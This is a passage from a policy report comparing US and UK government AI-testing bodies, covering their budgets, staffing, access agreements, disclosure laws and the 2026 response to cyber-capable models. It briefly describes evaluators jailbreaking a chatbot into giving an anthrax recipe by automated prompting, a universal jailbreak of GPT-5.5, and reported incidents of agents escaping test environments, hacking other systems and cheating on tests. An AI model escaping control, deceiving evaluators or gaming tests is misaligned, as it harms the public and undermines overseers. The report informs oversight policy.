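For fiscal 2027, the White House asked Congress for more money for the center. NIST (2026) planned to increase funding for the center's work from $11 million to $28 million, with more testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and more analysis of Chinese models. IFP puts the request at $27 million. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million and told NIST to use part of it for grants on the security of AI chips, which would leave the center with less for testing than it had in 2026. The Senate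 Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began.

### The British figures

AISI's budget of £66 million a year and the £240 million it received in 2025, both reported by Mint, are mostly the same money. The £240 million was part of £2 billion that the government set aside for its AI plans, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly, £240 million is £60 million a year, close to AISI's stated budget.

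HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million announced in October 2026 as an additional investment in testing, research and technical standards, but does not give the period it covers. If AISI receives it over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise by £40 million, to a little over £100 million.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of £360 million, which presumably includes money from AISI's first years. This happens to equal £240 million plus £120 million, but the article came out months before the Budget.

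The increase followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic caused security problems during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Part of the new security money goes to new bodies that will need some of the same specialists as AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for one of them, a unit that will investigate rogue AI agents.

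### The skills and what they cost

The New York Times describes four AISI experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct requests, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. A team like this needs someone who can write the algorithm and someone who knows enough biology to judge whether the recipe would work. Evaluators also need engineers to build scaffolds and people to check transcripts that can be hundreds of pages long.

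People with machine learning skills can earn far more in industry than in government. According to the America First Policy Institute, the ordinary federal pay scale has a maximum of $195,200, while median pay for software engineers at AI companies is over $500,000. Leading researchers can earn millions. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

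AISI's pay limit is almost the same in dollars as the American one, so it alone can't explain why AISI has so many more people. Private salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, which helps AISI compete for staff, but it also recruits Americans. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads one of its red teams, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

The center's budget does more to explain its size. IFP estimates that a technical employee at the top of the federal scale costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing. The center could not have employed many more people than it did, even with plenty of good candidates.

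### Hiring and keeping people

Federal hiring is slow. For most posts, managers must follow rigid rules for ranking and selecting candidates, which Congress designed to prevent favouritism. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, is letting agencies skip most of these steps for technical AI roles until 2028. This makes it easier to hire applicants but does little to attract them.

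Candidates for work on weapons also need a security clearance, which can add months to hiring and is normally open only to US citizens. The America First Policy Institute says most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals. If so, the citizenship requirement excludes much of the talent regardless of pay.

New staff may not stay long. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". Short terms make a lower salary easier to accept, but they require constant recruiting. If the center had 25 people on two-year terms, it would have to replace about a dozen every year, and each newcomer would need time to learn the tests.

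Political decisions have added to the turnover. Early in 2025, the Trump administration set out to dismiss probationary employees across the government, those in their first year or two in a post. Such cuts are especially dangerous for a new office, where almost everyone is a recent hire. ABC News reports further departures from the center, which also lost two directors in 2026. In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials, at least a tenth of the center's staff of 20 to 30, to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

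### How AISI recruited

Unlike most government jobs, those at AISI let specialists test leading models before release, work closely with the companies that make them, and use public supercomputers. Its leaders are also well known in the field. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

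AISI describes itself as a startup within the government. It can exceed its usual pay limit for senior leaders, who attract junior researchers. A multi-year budget also helps with recruitment, since candidates can expect the job to exist in two years. The US center gets its funding one year at a time, and as of July 2026 no law required it to exist.

The center's main difficulty is that it has too few technical staff, but it has still attracted some prominent researchers. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

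### What special hiring powers can do

The US government has several ways to hire technical staff outside the normal system or pay them more, but most have a limit that matters for the center:

- **Bonuses.** Agencies can pay up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, but total pay cannot exceed $250,600. Someone earning $195,200 reaches that limit with a bonus of about 28%.
- **Higher salaries.** OPM can approve "critical position pay" above that limit. NIST also has special pay scales for senior scientists, which IFP recommends using for team leaders.
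- **Secondments.** Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres can lend staff to an agency and share the cost. AI companies cannot take part. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme with private firms, which the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend to AI posts across the government.
- **Fellowships.** The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, recruits groups of 1,000 technologists for terms of one or two years. It received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, but each agency has to pay its fellows' salaries.

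These powers would mainly help the center hire faster, and a few could narrow the pay gap for its most senior people. Only shared secondments would reduce the cost of a larger staff. On $10 million a year, the center could afford few fellows, even if many applied. The America First Policy Institute proposes that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary.

Seconded staff cost the center less, and those from universities or nonprofits have fewer commercial conflicts of interest than those from AI companies. But IFP considers secondments a stopgap that could not support even a small version of the center.

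### Conflicts of interest

Many people who can test advanced models learned how at the companies that make them. If they join the federal government, they may have to sell most of their shares in private technology firms. This removes a conflict of interest, but it can cost them far more than the cut in salary.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, sold a stake in Anthropic after he joined the government. He told The New York Times, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all." Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching a valuation of $900 billion when the newspaper wrote about him. Ignoring dilution, a $10,000 stake would have grown to more than $2 million between those two valuations.

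Evaluators who sell their shares can still have conflicts of interest over the jobs they take after leaving government. An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and one who has tested several companies' models may know secrets that would interest their next employer. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had tested would reduce both risks, but it would also make the job less attractive to the people a government most needs.

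The America First Policy Institute's proposed "Tech Force Reserve" would make the problem worse by letting members work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. The institute wants to try this at the Pentagon first, where a company's engineer might help the military adopt software. The reserve would be a poor way to staff an evaluation team, because an employee of one AI company could end up testing a competitor's unreleased model.

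A government that excluded everyone with an industry background would lose much of its expertise, and political hostility to a particular company can have a similar effect. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason.

Money from companies can also create conflicts of interest. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, and Microsoft promised support, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. This is less troubling than if OpenAI paid AISI to evaluate its models, but a company that AISI tests is still helping to fund AISI's wider work. In the United States, the proposed EPIC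 Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST, including the center's fellowships and partnerships.

### The case for a larger center

IFP estimated what the center would need to carry out the tasks that President Trump's AI Action Plan gave it. A limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers and set basic standards, but it would have little time to work with industry or intelligence agencies. A fully equipped center would cost up to $84 million:

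| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | About $32 million |

IFP based these estimates on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at bodies such as AISI. It used the top ordinary federal salary for every post, which probably overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

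IFP seems too optimistic in assuming that the center could use a set of tests for many years before the tests needed major changes, which would let engineers build them first and then move on to other work. Two models have already solved AISI's Zero Energy range, which took five months to build. If models solve other tests as quickly, building tests will be a permanent expense.

IFP's formula leaves about $6 million of the $84 million for computing. This may be enough for many tests of closed models, which run on the developer's machines. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so one technical employee costs as much as about 2,000 such runs. Testing the largest open-weight models is more demanding because the center has to find its own machines.

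Tests that use secret information about weapons also need computers cleared for classified work, and the America First Policy Institute describes a severe shortage of these. In 2025, the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips for its classified network, and its chief data officer knew of nothing comparable elsewhere in the Defense Department. Mozilla recommends more than twice that number of chips to run the AI model Kimi K3.

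Other estimates are similar but less detailed. The America First Policy Institute recommends $50 million to $100 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Kratsios that the center would need "closer to $100 million a year", and Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources. Obernolte's own bill to establish the center in law provides only $20 million.

FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the center would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million. Even the $20 million would only be permission to spend, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

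The administration could fund the center without Congress by moving money within NIST. IFP points to NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, most of which managers can reallocate. But the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting this account by $249 million. If that cut took effect, money for the center would have to come from laboratories that were already losing funds.

### Whether money would bring influence

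Transformer argues that the center has lacked influence as well as money. The center's staff appear to have tested Anthropic's most advanced models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, but they had little part in the decision. Companies and other agencies had no legal duty to follow the center's advice. A budget of $84 million would have paid for more and better tests, but senior officials could still have ignored the results.

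Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expected the $20 million bill to let the center do much the same work "a little bit better". According to Transformer, legal recognition under the bill would make the center harder for an administration to abolish and might help it recruit. Some lawmakers have considered moving the center out of NIST or into another department.

AISI's record complicates this argument, because AISI has no regulatory powers either. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on several models credit AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and mention none found by the center. Companies have a practical reason to listen to testers who find flaws they missed, and finding such flaws takes staff and time. AISI also has close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence agencies, so its larger budget only partly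 explains its record.

The center therefore seems to need a bigger budget to match AISI's influence with companies, though more money would do less to change who makes decisions in the White House. It would also let several teams test different models at the same time, which matters when releases are only weeks apart.

### How much of the work AI can do

Evaluators already automate much of their routine work. NIST (2026) lists automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics among the center's activities, and AISI uses AI models to grade written answers and search transcripts for cheating. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's check for faulty tests would need more than 1,000 hours to read them all. A model can save much of that time by picking out the suspicious ones for staff to read.

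Savings may be larger in test design, since it is the most expensive item in IFP's estimate. AI tools can write much of the code for a simulated network or a new set of tasks. But specialists still have to decide whether a task resembles a real attack, and a design mistake can spoil every later result, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy showed.

Relying on AI also makes evaluators more dependent on the companies they oversee. The best model for finding another model's mistakes may come from the same developer and have the same weaknesses. Evaluators can use models from several companies and check a sample of the results by hand, but both take staff time. AI does little to shorten laboratory trials with human participants, such as the eight-week trial in Boston.

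## From voluntary access to legal rights to information, 2024 to 2026

Even good evaluators can only test what a company lets them see. Laws in the European Union and California now require AI developers to disclose some information, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. The disclosures are mostly documents, and a government still needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before its release, which gives earlier warning.

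### What evaluators need to see

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark thought officials could manage with an ordinary customer's access. Many of the questions that governments now ask require more:

| What the evaluator sees | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| The public service | What can a customer get the model to do, and how hard is it to get past the safeguards? |
| A version with reduced safeguards | What could someone do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights? |
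| The model's written reasoning | Did the model cheat, recognise the test or plan to mislead? |
| The weights | What could further training bring out, and does the model's internal activity fit its answers? |
| Training records and saved versions | When did a behaviour appear, and did the training reward it? |
| The company's own test results | What did the company already know, and were its tests any good? |
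| Usage and incident records | What has gone wrong in practice? |
| Models used only inside the company | What dangers exist before any release? |

A tester with only the public version of a model can't tell whether the model could have carried out a request it refused. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing the safeguards requires the exact version that customers will use, so a full evaluation needs both versions.

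Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary of it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

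A company's internal models may be more capable than any model on sale, and staff may already be using them as agents with access to the company's own systems. Officials who see only released products don't learn about such a model until its launch.

### Agreements with governments

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements were voluntary and covered testing before and after release. For the institute's first published evaluation, it and AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, and testers who jailbroke it got answers that its safeguards should have prevented, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*.

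On 5 May 2026 the center, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased advanced models. The agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, which is useful for weapons tests because many of the government's weapons specialists work outside the Commerce Department.

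CAISI's forty evaluations are a lot for a staff of 20 to 30, but outsiders can't judge most of them. Its detailed public reports have mainly covered Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission.

AISI also relies on companies' consent. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both government institutes and had given outside testers early versions of o3, then the final candidates for release. Under a voluntary system, the company decides which parts of which governments get access. In April 2026, when Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview, AISI had the model but the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, reportedly did not, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

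Even a cooperative company may not let evaluators test the version it releases. When AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. Transformer noted that OpenAI also had no obligation to act on AISI's findings.

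An agreement could solve this by giving evaluators the final version for a fixed number of days before release. The company would then have to finalize its safeguards earlier, which could slow it down relative to competitors.

### When a company gives little time or declines

Short tests tend to make a model look less capable than it is. METR had relatively little time to test o3 in 2025 and said that more elicitation effort would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

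Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, also had little time when they investigated a security incident at OpenAI in summer 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

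If a company declines to take part at all, a government that cannot legally compel access can still test the model once it is public. Its testers will not see the model's raw reasoning or a version with reduced safeguards, and any warning will come after release. Executive Order 14409, which provides for government access to covered frontier models before release, also relies on voluntary cooperation.

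Governments have some influence as customers. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before purchase. This gives companies that want federal business a reason to cooperate. Governments have less of this influence over models that a company keeps to itself or gives away.

### Assessors inside the companies

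In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Such evaluators could watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent evaluators.

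Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It would instead show this information to evaluators, who would publish their reasoned conclusions.

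On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ a great deal:

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
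| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and nothing about internal-only models can appear |
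| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR has the broadest access at Anthropic, although it cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR's tier adds employee-like access. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review.

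OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower than the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

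The lack of access to Slack matters most for questions about the company's conduct. An assessor who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning needs the messages from that week, and the documents the company selects may not include them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four projects but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The access may well be enough for narrower technical questions, such as whether OpenAI's tests catch deception.

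The publication terms restrict some of the most useful findings. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so, but readers won't know how important the missing information is.

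Transluce will send its full findings, including anything it learns about internal-only models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The contract gives governments no right to see those findings. Embedded assessors could give officials better evidence than officials could gather with a customer's access, but only if officials have a way to obtain it.

### What the laws require

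The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier models". All three use computing power as a first test:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
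| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Any | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

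A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion (3% of turnover) under the European law and up to $1 million (0.002%) for a single violation under the Californian one.

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. This can happen during training, so the Commission may hear about a model well before release. The developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is comparably capable. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a specialised biology model such as Evo, which worried NTIA, would probably fall outside them.

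Officials can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough to judge whether it is complying, evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, they can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online service or other technical means. They can also order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading information risks a fine. That risk is the largest difference from the agreements in the United States and Britain, under which refusing has no legal consequence.

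A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out what the Act's general duties mean in practice. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to send the AI Office a written safety framework and a report on each model. They also promise to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find suitable evaluators. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report on an incident:

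- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Signing is voluntary, and developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

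California's law, SB 53, relies more on publication and gives the state no right to test models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

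New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and later amended it to resemble SB 53. The main differences are a shorter reporting deadline and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Since August 2023, China has required companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Much of the testing concerns forbidden political content. The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so the filings are of little use for early warning of dangerous abilities.

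### What incident reporting has produced

The public has learned very little from the new reporting duties so far. Incident reports to California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. Reports to the AI Office are subject to confidentiality rules, and New York's duty has not begun.

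SB 53 also defines a reportable incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model uses it to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers could therefore fall outside the definition.

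The investigative subpoena, an older legal power, has produced more information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on OpenAI in October 2026. On 16 November the state sued, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public, as Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports. The complaint cites more than 80 cases that OpenAI disclosed to Bonta's office in which agents escaped the company's control during testing, though these were not necessarily successful attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

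IBTimes UK reports that the suit makes two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The state wants court orders, repayment of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The European Commission is close to using its new powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

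The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents attacked real systems, although neither company had planned a real-world test. If the lawyers are right, the Act would have a large gap, because some of the most serious incidents have involved models that were not yet on sale.

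### Compulsion and consent

Companies worry most about trade secrets. CNA reports that, according to a person familiar with past negotiations who spoke to Reuters, information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. For example, an assessor may need to know how a company rewards a model during training to explain why it deceives, but competitors would also want that information.

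The AI Act lets officials see the information and binds them to confidentiality. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under OpenAI's pilots, an assessor can appeal a redaction to executives and then to the board's safety committee, but nobody outside the company or its foundation decides the appeal.

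Sharing also creates security risks. A copy of a model's weights in a government office gives thieves another target, and a detailed test report could show attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. It is therefore usually better for evaluators to work where the information is already held. Staff from METR and Transluce work on equipment that the companies provide, so sensitive files can stay in the building. However, the company then controls the room and the machines, and can probably see which files its assessors open.

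High thresholds protect small firms. A start-up with $20 million in revenue is exempt from most of California's requirements, and few small firms can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the state's compute threshold. But a small firm can buy or download a capable model and make it more dangerous with a little further training. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, so more companies have to pay for tests and lawyers.

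Evaluation also needs funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, for a combined total of at least $400 million a year. That is almost five times what IFP thinks a fully equipped US center would cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by fees from companies that opt in. Shared funding could help smaller auditors enter the market, but the scheme would not cover companies that choose not to join.

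The best argument for voluntary access is that it can encourage candour. Engineers who trust an evaluator may mention problems that nobody asked about, while a company that fears a fine may have its lawyers write the shortest report the law permits. California's lawsuit could make companies more guarded, since the complaint against OpenAI includes figures the company supplied. The lawsuit could also discourage them from looking for such incidents.

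Voluntary openness has limits because companies are most likely to withhold information when it is embarrassing or might delay a release, which is when a government most needs it. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations, but a government can't count on every company doing so.

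In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and removes identifying details, while other agencies investigate accidents and enforce the rules. A similar arrangement for AI could protect companies that promptly report a near miss, as long as they did not cause it deliberately, and punish those that hide one. It would work best alongside a legal duty to provide basic facts such as the existence of a new model, the results of its safety tests and any serious incident. Companies and evaluators could then negotiate deeper access, and the government would not have to rely on those talks for all its information.

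### Testing without exposing secrets

Some disputes over access would be easier to settle if evaluators could test a model without either side revealing its secrets. A developer wants to protect its weights, and a government may have questions about weapons that it can't show to the developer. NIST lists a research and development agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing data while its owner keeps control of it.

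One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's operator can't read:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, and the government encrypts its questions.
2. The chip produces a signed statement showing exactly which program is running inside the enclave.
3. Each side checks the statement and then sends the enclave its key.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

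The enclave can also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If the released model has the same hash, the company did not replace it with another version after the test. This could help with the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5, but the hash would have to cover the filters and other software around the model as well as its weights.

Enclaves suit fixed question sets better than open-ended investigation. If only a score comes out, testers can't read the transcripts to check whether the model cheated or a tool broke. They also can't watch where the model fails and improve the scaffold, which AISI does over weeks of elicitation. Releasing the transcripts would solve this but might expose the secret questions. A compromise is to let a few cleared staff read the transcripts on site.

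Usage records require a different approach because they contain customers' private conversations. An evaluator can send the company a question, such as how many accounts asked for help with a kind of attack, and receive a total without seeing any conversation. The company's software can add a small random number to the total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is counted in it. This works well for common events. But if the true total is three and the random number is often as large as ten, the evaluator can't tell whether the event happened at all, so detecting rare, serious incidents still requires someone with permission to read the records.

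## The American response to models with strong cyber capabilities, April to November 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted commercial AI models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. The government had no law written for this purpose, and officials had not yet set the threshold that President Trump had ordered them to set that month.

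### Why Mythos alarmed officials

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in open-source software that specialists had examined for decades, then on its own combine several of them into a complete attack. People who can do this are scarce and expensive, so a model that does it cheaply could lead to many more attacks. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response, largely because of the danger to the financial system.

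Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. It coordinated this with US security agencies, which later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad.

Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more organizations to the list. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might have Chinese connections. According to a person close to the company, Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite The Washington Post, the longer list damaged officials' trust in Anthropic,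 and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the company's next release.

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were already poor. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. This makes it harder to tell how much of the later dispute was about security.

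By early May, the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, prompted by Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary instead. The review period had also shrunk from 90 days to 30 during drafting, which helped win over sceptics in the industry, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*.

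### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the defence of government networks, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the release of advanced models. Its section on releases gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

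The director of the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The NSA knows a lot about attack tools that aren't public, so it can judge what a model would add. But it also conducts its own hacking operations and may want early access to strong models for them.

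Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

Just Security points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although many people took the order to mean a 30-day review before public release. The order does not define those partners, limit how long their early access lasts or set a date by which the public gets the model. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a covered model to a small group of partners indefinitely.

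The order also bars reading its section on releases as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what that section authorises. A later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

Compared with NTIA's 2024 plan, the order provides an indicator and a threshold for one kind of risk, but no responses. It does not specify what happens if the 30 days of testing reveal a serious problem. It also provides no new money and leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which President Biden's order had covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly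 or if the review is too short to find the risks.

### The directive of 12 June

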